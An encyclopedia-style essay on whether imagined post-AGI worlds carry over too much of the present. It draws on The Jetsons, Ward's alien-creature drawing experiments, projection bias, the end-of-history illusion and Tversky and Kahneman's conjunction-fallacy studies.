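# Bias toward the familiar in imagined worlds after artificial general intelligence

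## What counts as a bias toward the familiar

*The Jetsons*, an American animated comedy first broadcast in 1962, is about a family living in 2062. George Jetson commutes by flying car, a robot maid helps at home, and moving pavements carry shoppers. But George still has an office, a boss and a job at Spacely Space Sprockets, and his wife Jane is still a housewife who serves him drinks and asks about his day. In *Imagining the future* (2017), Policy Lab, a British government team that helps officials think about the future, pointed out that Jane pays for her shopping in cash. The team attributed this to people taking what they know now and putting it into a future setting.

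A bias toward the familiar is a systematic tendency to carry more of the present into an imagined future than the premises of that future justify. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans can do. Such machines would presumably change the world a good deal, yet people who imagine living alongside them often keep money, jobs, firms, states and ordinary human beings much as they are. It is hard to tell whether this reflects a bias, because no post-AGI world exists to compare with the imagined ones.

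The cartoon itself is a messier example than its critics tend to allow. Policy Lab saw no screens in it, but George's boss appears on wall-mounted screens, and in one episode Jane calls the doctor by videophone when her son feels ill. Nor did the makers always err on the side of too little change. The Conversation's *What The Jetsons got right and very wrong* faults them for keeping women at home and workers in the office, but also for giving George a working week of two hours, when most people's hours have fallen only marginally since the 1960s. (The year 2062 is still 36 years off, so strictly speaking the verdict is early.)

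### AGI and the world after it

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed definition of AGI. Many of the proposed definitions come from companies and are influenced by those companies' own models. Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that some current models already amount to a kind of AGI, since Anthropic's model Claude writes code about as well as the company's top engineers. By that definition, the post-AGI world looks familiar because it is the present. The dispute about bias concerns more capable systems and a society that has had time to use them. In this sense, a post-AGI world is any imagined society in which people have already built AGI and put it to wide use.

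Small differences in how AGI is defined affect whether a picture of the world after it counts as biased. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, take AGI to mean systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. "Most" leaves room for some human jobs, and much more room than "essentially all" would. They also distinguish the first demonstration of a capability from its deployment, and both from the transformation of society. The gaps between these stages may be long. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Other methods give much earlier dates for AGI, but the charge of bias depends more on the 69-year gap between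 the two answers. An author who shows people still going to work after AGI may simply be picturing a year soon after it arrives.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word in a 2014 book of that name, but the idea goes back at least to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people ever needed to make. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) criticizes writers for often using these terms interchangeably. Mixing them up is a problem because a scenario with an ordinary economy and very good artificial workers is far easier to defend than one where the same economy exists alongside minds that outclass everyone in it.

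Even specialists can work on the subject for years without thinking its premise through. In *Taking AGI Literally*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2026) writes that after two years working on the economics of AI, he had never really asked what the world would be like if computers could literally do everything humans do. On reflection, he thought it might happen, and that if it did, "things would go bananas". This is one man's introspection, so it shows only that the lapse is possible.

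### What tends to stay the same

Five distortions come up often in arguments about these imagined worlds. The first is that institutions such as the firm, the wage, property and the state survive unchanged. The second is that change is slow enough for people to adjust as they always have. The third is that the main characters are still unenhanced humans, meaning biological people without major genetic, neural or digital alteration. The fourth is that writers treat their own culture as everybody's. The fifth is that a story with names, dates and a plot can seem likelier than the bare claim inside it, although every added detail is one more thing that could turn out false.

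Most of these are easy to find in *The Jetsons*. In Smithsonian magazine's *50 Years of the Jetsons* (2012), Matt Novak wrote that the characters hardly think of disturbing the political or social order, and wondered what difference a single African-American character might have made. The Independent's *Back to the future* traced the show's "ideal" American family, "changed only by technology", to makers who were middle-class and white. The characters' bodies have not changed either. Smithsonian magazine's *Recapping "The Jetsons"* describes the opening scene, in which Jane exercises her fingers, the only part of her that the push-button household still tires.

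One episode of *The Jetsons* nearly follows its premise through. Smithsonian magazine's *The Episode Where George Jetson Rages Against the Machine* recounts how a robot named Uniblab arrives at the office as George's rival and secretly records him criticizing the boss. Then somebody spikes the robot's oil, it acts drunk in front of the investors, and everything goes back to how it was. Viewers never learn what would happen to George, or to his employer, Spacely Space Sprockets, if the robot worked.

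Less familiar pictures of the future were available at the time. In January 1959 the magazine *Parade* warned that "almost nothing familiar on earth today will survive" in a robotised world. It predicted that only a privileged few would have the right to a job, and that people would become famous for inventing parlour games. Yet this imagined world still had celebrities, prizes for the best rock garden, and juvenile delinquents, who vandalised robots. Psychologists use the term "structured imagination" for this tendency of newly imagined things to take on the typical features of known examples.

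### Depicting, expecting and wanting

We can't infer from *The Jetsons* what its makers thought 2062 would be like. They were making a comedy, and a shouting boss is funnier than an economy without bosses. Depiction is what someone portrays, expectation is what they think likely, and preference is what they want. The three can differ in the same person. A novelist may give her heroine rent to pay and a tiresome employer so that readers can relate to her, yet think it quite unlikely that either rent or employers will exist in 2100.

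In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) separated imagination from expectation when they interviewed 60 students in Budapest. They asked each student to imagine a good and a bad future with AI, regardless of likelihood, and asked separately what the student expected to happen. One student distinguished fiction from prediction unprompted, saying that books and films need conflict to find an audience, "so, they're not painting the future". Another said the good future was easier to imagine because it seemed likelier and he wanted it to happen. His answer combines imagination, expectation and preference, which suggests that the three may be hard to separate without the right questions.

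Audiences also blur the line between parody and forecast. *The Jetsons* borrowed from real forecasts of its day, including a 1962 book that predicted ultrasonic dishwashers and instant language translators. Later, according to BackStory's *Segment from The Future Then*, Americans began to measure their actual present and future against this parody of middle-class life in 1962. Some of them came to treat it as a forecast that had failed to come true.

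Depictions can do harm even if nobody believes them. In Real Life's *Same Old*, the communication scholar Sun-ha Hong argues that popular visions of technology recycle the same office and the same kitchen until other arrangements come to seem implausible. The examples include non-comic work, such as a 1992 newspaper story about the "Office of the 21st Century" in which a lift greets an employee by name, remembers her floor and shows her an email from her boss asking for a project analysis. Hong's argument could be correct even if every engineer involved privately expected something stranger. But it is about the influence of these depictions, and showing that a forecaster made an error requires separate proof.

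### Standards for calling a picture biased

The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Bias*, treats bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A biased coin, for example, departs from the standard of a fair one. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that systematic errors are not always biases. People who once believed that the sun goes round the earth were mistaken but hardly biased, since they were fitting their beliefs to the evidence they had. The reviewer also imagines an incompetent referee who favours neither team because he makes the same wrong call against both equally often. If this is right, anyone alleging a bias toward the familiar must show that the errors lean toward the present and give some reason to think that a sensible use of the available evidence would not have produced them.

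What standard could do the job for a world that does not exist? Three are usable.

The laws of probability are the strictest standard. Two things together can never be more probable than either of them alone (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)). Judging otherwise is the conjunction fallacy, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists among the most studied violations of rational norms. Anyone who thinks "AI does all office work by 2040 and the state pays former clerks a pension" is more likely than "AI does all office work by 2040" has made a mistake, whatever happens by then. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond called this kind of test a coherence test, as opposed to a correspondence test, which checks judgements against events. *Introduction to the special issue* (Dunwoody, 2009) quotes Hammond's observation that a coherence test can work even where no test of accuracy is available. This makes it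 usable for judgements about AGI, which can't be tested for accuracy. The weakness of the standard is that a person's judgements can be fully coherent and still be wrong.

Past forecasts can be tested for correspondence because their outcomes are known. In the 1960s, for example, optimists expected automation to bring a "leisure society" by 2000, and it did not arrive. That forecast overstated change, but showing which way forecasters usually lean takes a broader record than a handful of famous errors. Because that record concerns other technologies, applying its lesson to artificial general intelligence requires a further argument.

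An imagined world can also be inconsistent with its own premises. This happens when an author supposes that anyone can start another copy of an AI worker for the price of running it, and then relies on comparative advantage to keep human wages where they are. Comparative advantage is the principle that even a worker who is worse at everything can find something worth doing, because the better worker's time is limited. Jan Kulveit points out in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* that when copies are cheap, the better worker's time is hardly limited, so the principle remains true but the wage it supports may fall to a ten-thousandth of the legal minimum. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a related result in a formal model, where wages converge to the cost of the computing needed to reproduce human work, so how low they end up depends on the price of computing.

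Of the three, this last standard fits post-AGI pictures best, I would have said, were it not so easy to abuse.

Critics can read their own premises into a scenario whose author never stated any, and then fault the author for ignoring them. The standards can also conflict. *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* argues that anyone who takes the premises of AGI seriously ends up with an economy growing by well over 100% a year, but concedes that this contradicts abundant historical experience. A forecaster therefore has to depart from either the premises, by predicting modest growth, or the historical record, by predicting explosive growth.

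### The case for continuity

Perhaps, though, people imagine familiar futures because continuity is a good forecast. Much of any future resembles its past. 2026 still has offices, schools, marriages and banknotes, as 1962 did. In *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, Armstrong, Green and Graefe advise forecasters to be conservative, meaning consistent with cumulative knowledge about the present and the past. They found 150 experimental comparisons relevant to their guidelines, and all of them supported the guidelines. Even Kulveit grants that when technologists predicted that earlier technologies would remake society through free knowledge and instant communication, economists who assumed that nothing fundamental would happen were mostly right.

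Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a golden rule?*, accept the main ideas behind the conservative rule but deny that forecasters should apply it automatically, because it addresses the average situation. Its relevance to AGI therefore depends on whether AGI is an average situation. Kulveit thinks it is not, because earlier machines were tools that amplified human effort, whereas AGI systems might act, learn and multiply on their own. Sarma and colleagues likewise call AGI unprecedented and historical analogies of limited value. But if history is a poor guide, people who expect upheaval can't use it as evidence either, and must argue from their premises.

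Sometimes an argument about AGI leads to a familiar conclusion. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* rejects the common claim that money won't matter after AGI. It argues that AI that replaces labour makes the other inputs to production relatively more important, and so entrenches whoever already holds power. This reasoning can be disputed, but it is reasoning about AGI, and the fact that money still matters in its conclusion does not show that it is wrong.

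Sarma and colleagues give planners another reason not to anchor on "comfortable, seemingly probable futures": preparing for harder cases often produces tools that also work in easier ones. This reason would hold even if continuity were the best single forecast.

Different kinds of evidence test different parts of the charge. Laboratory experiments can show whether people copy what they know when they try to invent something new, whether they rate detailed stories as more likely than the bare claims those stories contain, and whether they underestimate steady percentage growth, but the tasks are always much smaller than imagining a whole society. Interviews and surveys can establish what people picture, expect and want, but not whether they are right. Close reading of published visions can identify the culture and the kind of human being they depict. Economic and philosophical arguments can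 test whether a picture is consistent with its premises, and some philosophers and novelists have argued that nobody could depict a world after superintelligence at all. Past forecasts can be compared with what happened, but they concern other technologies. Trials of foresight techniques, which are structured procedures for producing or testing pictures of the future, can show whether people imagine differently when they follow a method. It is harder to test whether they then imagine more accurately.

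## Experiments on imagining unfamiliar things

In experiments published in 1994, the psychologist Thomas Ward asked college students to imagine, draw and describe an animal from a distant planet. Most of them drew a creature with matching left and right sides and familiar sense organs and limbs, such as eyes and legs. Ward called this tendency structured imagination, because knowledge of real animals gave the students' inventions a predictable structure. The same features appeared even when he asked for creatures beyond the students' wildest imagination.

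In *Task Demands and Generative Thinking*, Ward and Sifonis (1997) asked some students to imagine alien animals, with no further guidance, and asked others to imagine creatures as wildly different from Earth's animals as they could. The two groups were equally likely to produce symmetrical creatures with standard senses and limbs. The second group's creatures were more novel, but mainly in how many sense organs and limbs they had.

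A third group of students imagined and described "things" that might live on another planet, and at first heard nothing about animals or drawing. They kept the symmetry but dropped standard senses and limbs more often than the other groups did, though 75% still included these features. Ward and Sifonis had only 105 students across the three groups, so the third group probably had about 35.

Symmetry is the most telling of the inherited features. Marsh, Bink and Hicks (1999), in *Conceptual priming in a generative problem-solving task*, point out that people asked to list the features of animals hardly ever mention it. The students who reproduced it had probably never thought of it as a feature, so it is hard to see how they could have decided to leave it out.

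Ward also looked at creatures invented by science fiction authors and found the same familiar properties. Authors can have good reasons for keeping things familiar, however. According to Scientific American's *A Failure of Imagination*, H. G. Wells held that a story should contain only one extraordinary assumption, which the writer then develops with strict logic and translates into common terms. A writer who follows this rule leaves most of the world unchanged on purpose, so we can't tell from the story whether the writer could have imagined something stranger.

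### How much the instructions suggest

Dennis and Little (2017), in *The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation*, object that the instructions in these experiments themselves call familiar examples to mind. The word "animal" is already a hint. Some versions of the task hint much more heavily. Birdsell (2019), in *Creative Cognition*, gave it to Japanese students in an English writing class, and of the 25 creatures they drew, 88% had eyes and 72% had legs. But Birdsell had asked the students to describe their creature's sense organs and appendages, so anyone whose creature had neither would have been short of things to write. (One student drew a chocolate bar, and gave it eyes, arms and legs.)

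To avoid such hints, Dennis and Little used abstract coloured blobs. They showed 113 students four blobs at a time, told them that all four belonged to one category, and asked them to draw another member. In every condition, the most common response was to copy one of the four. This only partly answers the objection. The students could no longer rely on dogs and cats, but they did have examples on the screen, and copying one was the easy way to get through 27 drawings.

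In other experiments, a single word changed what people imagined. Marsh and colleagues recount that when Ward told students the creature had feathers, they also gave it a beak. When he asked for an intelligent creature, they tended to draw something humanoid with clothes and possessions, much more often than students who had heard nothing about intelligence. That result bears directly on AGI, since intelligence is often the only thing people know about the machines they are trying to picture.

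Marsh and colleagues then tested whether people pick up a general idea as well as particular features. They showed 23 students three example creatures, each with fangs, spikes and a weapon, and told them not to copy anything. These students drew more fangs, spikes and weapons than 21 students who saw no examples, and also more horns, claws and armour, which none of the examples had. Hardly any of the people who saw such examples could say afterwards what the creatures had in common. In a second experiment, unscrambling mildly hostile sentences had a similar effect. That result deserves more caution. In 2018, many laboratories jointly repeated the older experiment behind the sentence method and found almost no effect on how people judged a stranger. The replication did not involve drawing creatures, but it weakens the case that a few hostile sentences can affect what people do next.

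### The path of least resistance

Ward's explanation is that inventing things takes effort, and people save effort by starting from the first usable model they find. He called this the path of least resistance. Someone asked to invent an alien animal recalls a known example, usually something as specific as a dog rather than "living thing" in general. They give the new creature that animal's properties, such as four legs, a head at the front and two eyes. Then they change a few to meet the request, perhaps by replacing the fur with scales or adding a third eye, and any they don't think to change stay the same.

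Ward's model predicts that when people imagine something new, they draw on the existing ideas that come to mind most readily. Ward's group tested this in 2002 with two groups of students. Thirty students wrote down the first 20 animals they could think of. Another 71 drew an animal from a planet very different from Earth, handed in the drawing, and then wrote about what had influenced them. Forty-five of the 71 named at least one specific Earth animal. The earlier and more often the first group had listed an animal, the more the second group tended to use it, with a correlation of 0.53. Neither how typical an animal seemed nor how much people liked it predicted its use.

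Humans were an exception. Only one of the 30 students who listed animals wrote "human", but 12 of the 71 who invented an animal based it on humans, more than on any other species. Without humans, the correlation rose to 0.72. The researchers suggested that people may organise their idea of animals around humans, or that they may count humans as animals only when the alternative is something from another planet.

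Some of the results are also hard for the model to explain. Students who named no Earth animal drew more original creatures, scoring 4.34 on a seven-point scale against 3.18 for the rest. But they were about as likely as the others to include symmetry, limbs and sense organs, each of which appeared in more than 90% of the drawings. They may have copied a particular animal without noticing, or they may have needed only the general idea of an animal, which already includes eyes and legs. What the students wrote afterwards can't show which explanation is right.

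The group's experiment on tools shows most clearly how people alter a retrieved example. The group asked 135 students to invent tools for an intelligent alien species, and told about half of them that the aliens had no arms, legs or other appendages. Yet 72% of this half named specific Earth tools as sources, compared with 64% of the others, and the hammer, which is made for hands, was the most common source overall. The students designing for limbless aliens changed the handle. Only 23% of them drew one, compared with 73% of the others, and many replaced it with a mouthpiece or a harness.

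None of this amounts to a fixed limit on what people can imagine. About a third of the students named no source. When the researchers asked for imaginary fruit, telling students to be as creative as they could made little difference, but telling them not to feel bound by fruit on Earth cut the share who relied on it from 66% to 48%. (Researchers have since tried instructions that make people start from abstract properties.)

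People can also accept one impossible change and still apply related everyday rules. Gong and Shtulman (2021), in *The Plausible Impossible*, asked Chinese students which of two magic spells would be harder to learn. Levitation ignores the need for support, so an object's weight should no longer matter. But 84% of those who had to choose said a bowling ball would be harder to levitate than a basketball. When other students could answer "equally difficult", the figure fell to 46%, which was still above chance. The difference disappeared when one group rated only the harder spells and another only the easier ones. So some of the effect may come from comparing two spells directly, which invites people to look for a reason to rank them.

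### A company after AGI

A writer asked to describe a company after AGI is likely to think first of a present-day technology company, with a chief executive, 400 employees in several departments, a product, investors and many customers. The writer projects all of these features onto the new company, then makes the obvious change and replaces the 400 employees with AI agents. The chief executive now gives instructions to software, and a product that used to take a year takes a week. The picture looks radical because all 400 employees are gone.

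But much of the ordinary company is unchanged. The agents are still divided into departments, with one doing the marketing and another the legal work, as if each had trained for years in its profession. People specialise partly because learning a second trade takes so long, and a system that can do all cognitive work may have no such reason. The company still has a human chief executive, although running a company is cognitive work too. Its customers still have money to spend, presumably from salaries, and so must work for employers who have not made the same change. The company also still has owners, a boundary between inside and outside, and a product that it sells at a price. As with the hammer in the tool experiment that has a harness instead of a handle, the author has changed one part of something familiar and kept the rest.

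Some of these features may well belong in the picture. The law could require a human director, for example, or investors could insist on having a person to blame. Customers might live on dividends or public payments. An author who had thought about this might draw the same company as one who hadn't, and readers couldn't tell which from the drawing alone. The three steps only identify features that nobody has yet decided on. They don't settle whether firms, wages and prices would survive, which is an economic question.

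### Whether familiar features are mistakes

Eyes are useful on any planet with enough light, and on Earth they have evolved independently many times, in animals as distantly related as squid and spiders. So a student who gives an alien eyes because dogs have them may be right, and a biologist reasoning carefully from the planet's conditions might draw them too. This is the main obstacle to using Ward's experiments as evidence of bias. They show that people copy familiar animals, but a bias toward the familiar means copying more than the premises justify, and the students had almost no premises to reason from.

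The usual way of scoring drawings of imaginary creatures measures only how unusual they look. Abraham and Windmann (2007), in *Creative cognition*, describe a version that gives a drawing one point each for being asymmetrical, lacking standard limbs, lacking standard sense organs, and having unusual limbs or sense organs. A creature with wheels for feet gains a point even if the wheels would not help it move. They warn that a participant who makes no effort and draws only a dot could get two points for the missing limbs and sense organs. They also tell scorers to judge only the drawing, though participants very often have "wonderful ideas about different worlds" and then draw something like a cow. A picture of the future could have the opposite fault, showing strange-looking machines in a society whose workings nobody had reconsidered.

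Imagining a society is also very different from imagining an animal. Ward's students had no particular reason to be right, whereas someone forecasting the effects of AGI may spend years on it, with colleagues who point out mistakes, which should help. But the forecaster also has far more to keep track of, and property law is easier to overlook than a pair of eyes. In *Creative Cognition, Conceptual Combination, and the Creative Writing of Stephen R. Donaldson*, Ward concedes more generally that laboratory studies may create "entirely artificial situations" and recommends comparing them with what creative people report about their own work.

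One example is Donaldson, a fantasy novelist who wanted to write about a man who refuses to believe in a fantasy world. He made no progress for about three years. Then he decided that the man should have leprosy, a disease he knew well because his father had treated people with it in India, and the story began to develop. People with leprosy must be constantly vigilant, which gives the hero a reason to fear a world that seems to cure him. Donaldson had found something new by combining two ideas he already had. But this is one novelist's recollection of a success, and we can't know what another method would have given him.

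### Building the future from memories

People also draw on what they already know when they imagine their own future, in this case their memories of past experiences. In 2007 the psychologists Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis proposed that people construct future events by recombining pieces of past ones, such as a person, a place and an object. Someone picturing next summer's holiday might put a new friend on a beach they visited as a child. On this account, memory is flexible enough to supply the parts of new scenes, but that flexibility also makes it prone to error because it doesn't keep each past event intact.

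One line of support comes from brain scanning. Addis, Schacter and Alana Wong gave volunteers cue words and asked them either to recall a past event or to imagine a future one, and found that the two tasks engaged much the same network, including the hippocampus, a structure that is essential for remembering events. Another comes from people with damage to that structure. In 2007 Demis Hassabis and colleagues asked five people with amnesia to imagine ordinary scenes such as lying on a beach. Most of them described something fragmentary and poor in detail compared with what healthy volunteers described. (Hassabis later co-founded the AI company DeepMind.)

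In 2008, Karl Szpunar and Kathleen McDermott found that people imagined future events in more detail when they set them somewhere familiar, as we would expect if people assemble the future from memories. An office full of robots should likewise be easier to picture than a society with no offices, whichever is more likely. But memory also helps people think of new things. Patients with amnesia from hippocampal damage do worse on tests of creative thinking, and people who imagine their future in more detail tend to think of more unusual uses for everyday objects.

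These results may not apply directly to forecasts about society. In 2002 Stanley Klein and colleagues described a man known as D.B., who had lost his memory of his own past after a cardiac arrest. He could not imagine what he might be doing in the future, but he could still discuss problems the world was likely to face. This is only one case, but it suggests that people can use general knowledge to think about the world's future even without memories of their own lives. An economist can work out what happens to wages after AGI without picturing a scene, while a novelist usually pictures one, as perhaps does a survey respondent who has thirty seconds to say what life will be like.

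### Predicting one's own tastes

People can also carry the present into the future by assuming that they will want what they want now. In 2003 the economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin gave this a formal model and called it projection bias. Suppose that what someone gets out of a thing c depends on the state s they are in, such as hunger, so that its true value to them later will be u(c, s). While in their present state s′, they predict instead

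(1 − α) · u(c, s) + α · u(c, s′).

The number α runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the prediction is correct, and at 1 people assume that their present tastes will last. In between, they foresee which way their tastes will change but underestimate how much. If a job title is worth 8 to someone today and would be worth 2 in a world where nobody needed to work, then with an α of 0.5 they would expect it to be worth 5 in that world.

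Loewenstein and his co-authors drew on a 1998 experiment in which Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack that would arrive a week later. Some would receive it late in the afternoon, when they would probably be hungry, and others just after lunch. Among workers who could expect to be full when the snack arrived, 26% of those who were full when choosing picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 42% of those who were hungry. Among workers who could expect to be hungry, the figures were 56% and 78%. People allowed for their future hunger, but their present hunger also affected their choice.

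Later work found similar patterns outside the laboratory. Michael Conlin, O'Donoghue and Timothy Vogelsang reported in 2007 that people who ordered winter clothing from a catalogue on colder days were more likely to return it. In a 2015 study of more than 40 million car sales, Meghan Busse and colleagues found that buyers chose more convertibles in warm, sunny weather. They could not attribute this to projection bias alone, because good weather might instead draw a buyer's attention to the folding roof.

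All these people were predicting a state they had been in many times before. Nobody has lived after AGI, so a reasonable guess is that α is larger there, but no experiment has measured it. The model also covers only what people will value, so someone could badly misjudge how much they would miss their job and still be right that the job would disappear.

### The end-of-history illusion

Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked in 2013 whether people expect to stay the way they are, in studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In the first, 7,519 adults filled in a short personality questionnaire describing themselves as they were at the time. Some then filled it in again as they would have ten years earlier, and the others as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared the changes people predicted with the changes reported by people ten years older,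 so that 30-year-olds looking forward and 40-year-olds looking back were describing the same decade of life. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older reported. Further studies found the same for values and for preferences such as favourite foods. The researchers called this the end-of-history illusion, because people seemed to think they had only recently become who they would be for the rest of their lives.

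The older people may have exaggerated how much they had changed. To check, the researchers used an American survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. The actual changes were close to what people in the new study remembered and larger than what other participants predicted.

People who forecast sensibly could still appear to suffer from an illusion, because the researchers measured the size of the changes regardless of direction. Suppose that half of all people will become one point more outgoing over the next decade and half one point less, and that nobody knows which half they are in. The best guess for each person is then no change, even though everyone will change by one point.

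In one of the studies, participants said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 for a concert in the coming week by the band that had been their favourite ten years before. The gap suggests that people overestimate how long their tastes will last. However, the comparison isn't quite even, because people already know if they have gone off an old favourite, while a current favourite may still be one in ten years, and that chance is worth some money.

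Later research suggests that the size of the effect varies between groups of people. In 2022, Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura compared Americans with Japanese on personality and life satisfaction. They found a larger gap between past and predicted change among the Americans, who also viewed their past selves more negatively. People can also predict too much change. In 2008, Margie Lachman and colleagues used a long-running survey of Americans to show that younger adults expected their life satisfaction to rise by more than it did.

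## Experiments on why detailed stories seem likelier

Extra detail can make an imagined future seem likelier while making it less probable. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The first group's average estimate was 0.14%, and the second group's was 0.47% (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*).

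These averages violate the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A), because every scenario for 1983 that includes both an invasion and a suspension also includes a suspension.

People also judged the more detailed event likelier on other questions. Students at the University of British Columbia put the chance of a North American flood that would drown more than 1,000 people at 2.2%. Other students put the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1%, although a hurricane or a burst dam could cause one too. The average estimate was 0.22% for a 30% fall in American oil consumption and 0.36% for the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman wrote their questions to bring out such errors, so the results don't show how often people make them elsewhere.

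### How a cause makes an outcome seem likelier

When people think about an outcome together with a possible cause, they tend to judge how strongly the cause would lead to the outcome. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that this judgement raises people's estimate of the chance that both will happen. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1% chance of an invasion, and a 30% chance that relations would break off if it happened. The chance of both is 1% × 30%, or 0.3%. But the 30% is easier to judge, and an analyst who starts from it may not lower it enough. An analyst who hears only about a break in relations is not prompted to picture an invasion, and may struggle to think of any reason for the break.

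A question about heart attacks supports this explanation. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about Mr F., a man picked at random from a health survey, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second can't be more probable than the first, but 58% chose it. In another version, the second option was that Mr F. had had a heart attack and Mr G., an unrelated man, was over 55. Only 29% chose that option. Mr G.'s age doesn't affect Mr F.'s risk of a heart attack, so the link between age and heart attacks seems to explain about half of the errors.

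In a related problem, however, students who made the error estimated on average that 45% of the men surveyed were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Other students, asked what share of the men over 55 had had one, gave an average of 59%. The link between age and heart attacks seems to have raised the first group's estimates, but those students didn't simply report its strength.

### Details that fit what people already believe

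In their best-known question, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a single, outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Collins reports in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* that 85% of people who compared two statements about her thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. But when the researchers cut the description to "31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule, which says that two things together can't be likelier than either one alone. Adding feminism made the statement seem likelier only when it fit what people already believed about Linda.

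Readers have few beliefs about life after AGI to compare a story with, but they have many about companies, governments and workers. They know that governments often pay people who lose their jobs. If a writer says that AI does all office work and the state pays former clerks a pension, the pension seems to follow. If the writer says instead that the former clerks pool their memories and vote as one person, nothing in readers' experience connects this with the loss of office work. Each detail makes the story less probable, but readers are more likely to notice this with the pooled memories. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments used stories about bank tellers and heart attacks, not AGI.

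The most obvious details may add little to how likely a story seems. In another problem, students thought it more likely that a suspect had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police than that he had killed an employee. Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive tended to have this effect when the motive was plausible but did not come to mind immediately. They suspected that the oil effect was small because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of higher prices. Readers of a post-AGI story probably assume that money exists whether or not the writer mentions it. Mentioning a pension for clerks, which is familiar but perhaps not yet on their minds, may do more to make the story seem likely.

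### Six likely steps

Suppose a writer imagines that a company builds AGI by 2035. Other firms use it to replace most of their office staff. The government taxes those firms and pays every adult a monthly income. The next government continues the payments, and most of the former office workers stay in their home towns. If each of these six steps (counting the tax and the payments separately) has an 80% chance given all the steps before it, the chance that every step so far has happened falls from 80% after the first to 26% after the sixth.

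A reader who finds each step of a story plausible may conclude that the whole story is plausible too. Whatley and Agar (2025) use the term "horizon bias" for the tendency to think that a technological outcome is closer than it is, and argue that a seemingly clear sequence of steps makes this tendency worse. The probability of the whole story also depends heavily on small differences in the probability of each step. If each of six steps has a 90% chance given the steps before it, the whole story has a 53% chance. At 70% per step, it has a 12% chance. The same multiplication applies to chains of economic assumptions about wages and firms.

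The original story has a 26% chance, so it probably won't happen. It may well still be the most likely single story, since a version in which only the last step fails has a chance of less than 7%. The story's ending is more likely than the whole story, because people could end up living on public payments in their home towns by some other route.

In *Burdensome Details* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and human reasoning, advises readers to feel every added detail as a burden. He imagines someone predicting a nanotechnological war caused by China's refusal to follow an international control agreement, and asks how the forecaster knows it will be China. Evidence that such a war is possible doesn't show which country would start it, though combining the two claims in one story can make it seem to.

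Yudkowsky also suggests measuring a claim's improbability in bits. A claim with a one-in-two chance counts as one bit, and each further bit halves the chance, so a one-in-sixteen claim counts as four. A story that makes both claims has a total of five bits, or a one-in-32 chance. The bits add up in this way only if the second claim's chance is calculated assuming the first is true. Otherwise, a detail that follows almost automatically from the rest of the story would add far too many bits.

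### Possibilities that nobody mentions

Detail can also correct an estimate that was too low. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. When people compare a hypothesis H with an alternative A, their judgement depends on the support s that each description brings to mind:

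judged P(H) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)).

Suppose someone compares "most adults still have paid jobs after AGI" with "most adults do not". If the first has a support of 6 and the second 4, the person gives paid jobs a 60% chance. A friend then lists ways most adults might not have paid jobs. Machines could do the work more cheaply, people could live on dividends or public payments, or people could change so much that the idea of a job no longer applied to them. If the list raises the second support to 9, the chance of paid jobs falls to 6/15, or 40%. The friend has pointed out possibilities the person had overlooked, without supplying any new facts. A list of ways jobs might survive would push the estimate back up.

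People might treat such a list as a hint from the experimenter. To test this, Tversky and Koehler had people take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples had that many children. People had no reason to take this number as a hint, but the average estimates for the digits still added up to more than 100%.

Adding a condition with "and" can only lower a probability or leave it unchanged. Restating an event as a list of all the ways it could happen, joined by "or", doesn't change its probability. People tend to raise their estimate in both cases. With "and", it is always a mistake to judge the longer description likelier than the shorter one. With "or", the higher estimate may be more accurate, because the original description didn't bring some of the possibilities to mind.

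Imagining detailed scenarios may make forecasts worse. In experiments for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts to work through many scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. According to Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada's possible outcomes added up to 158%. As the scenarios became more specific, with Quebec leaving and Alberta drawing closer to the United States, each seemed more believable, and the experts found it harder to keep the others in mind.

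Accuracy also fell, because the experts raised their estimates for things that did not happen. The specialists Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas, were affected most, although in his other tests they forecast better than "hedgehogs" with one big theory. The hedgehogs avoided the error because they dismissed the odder scenarios.

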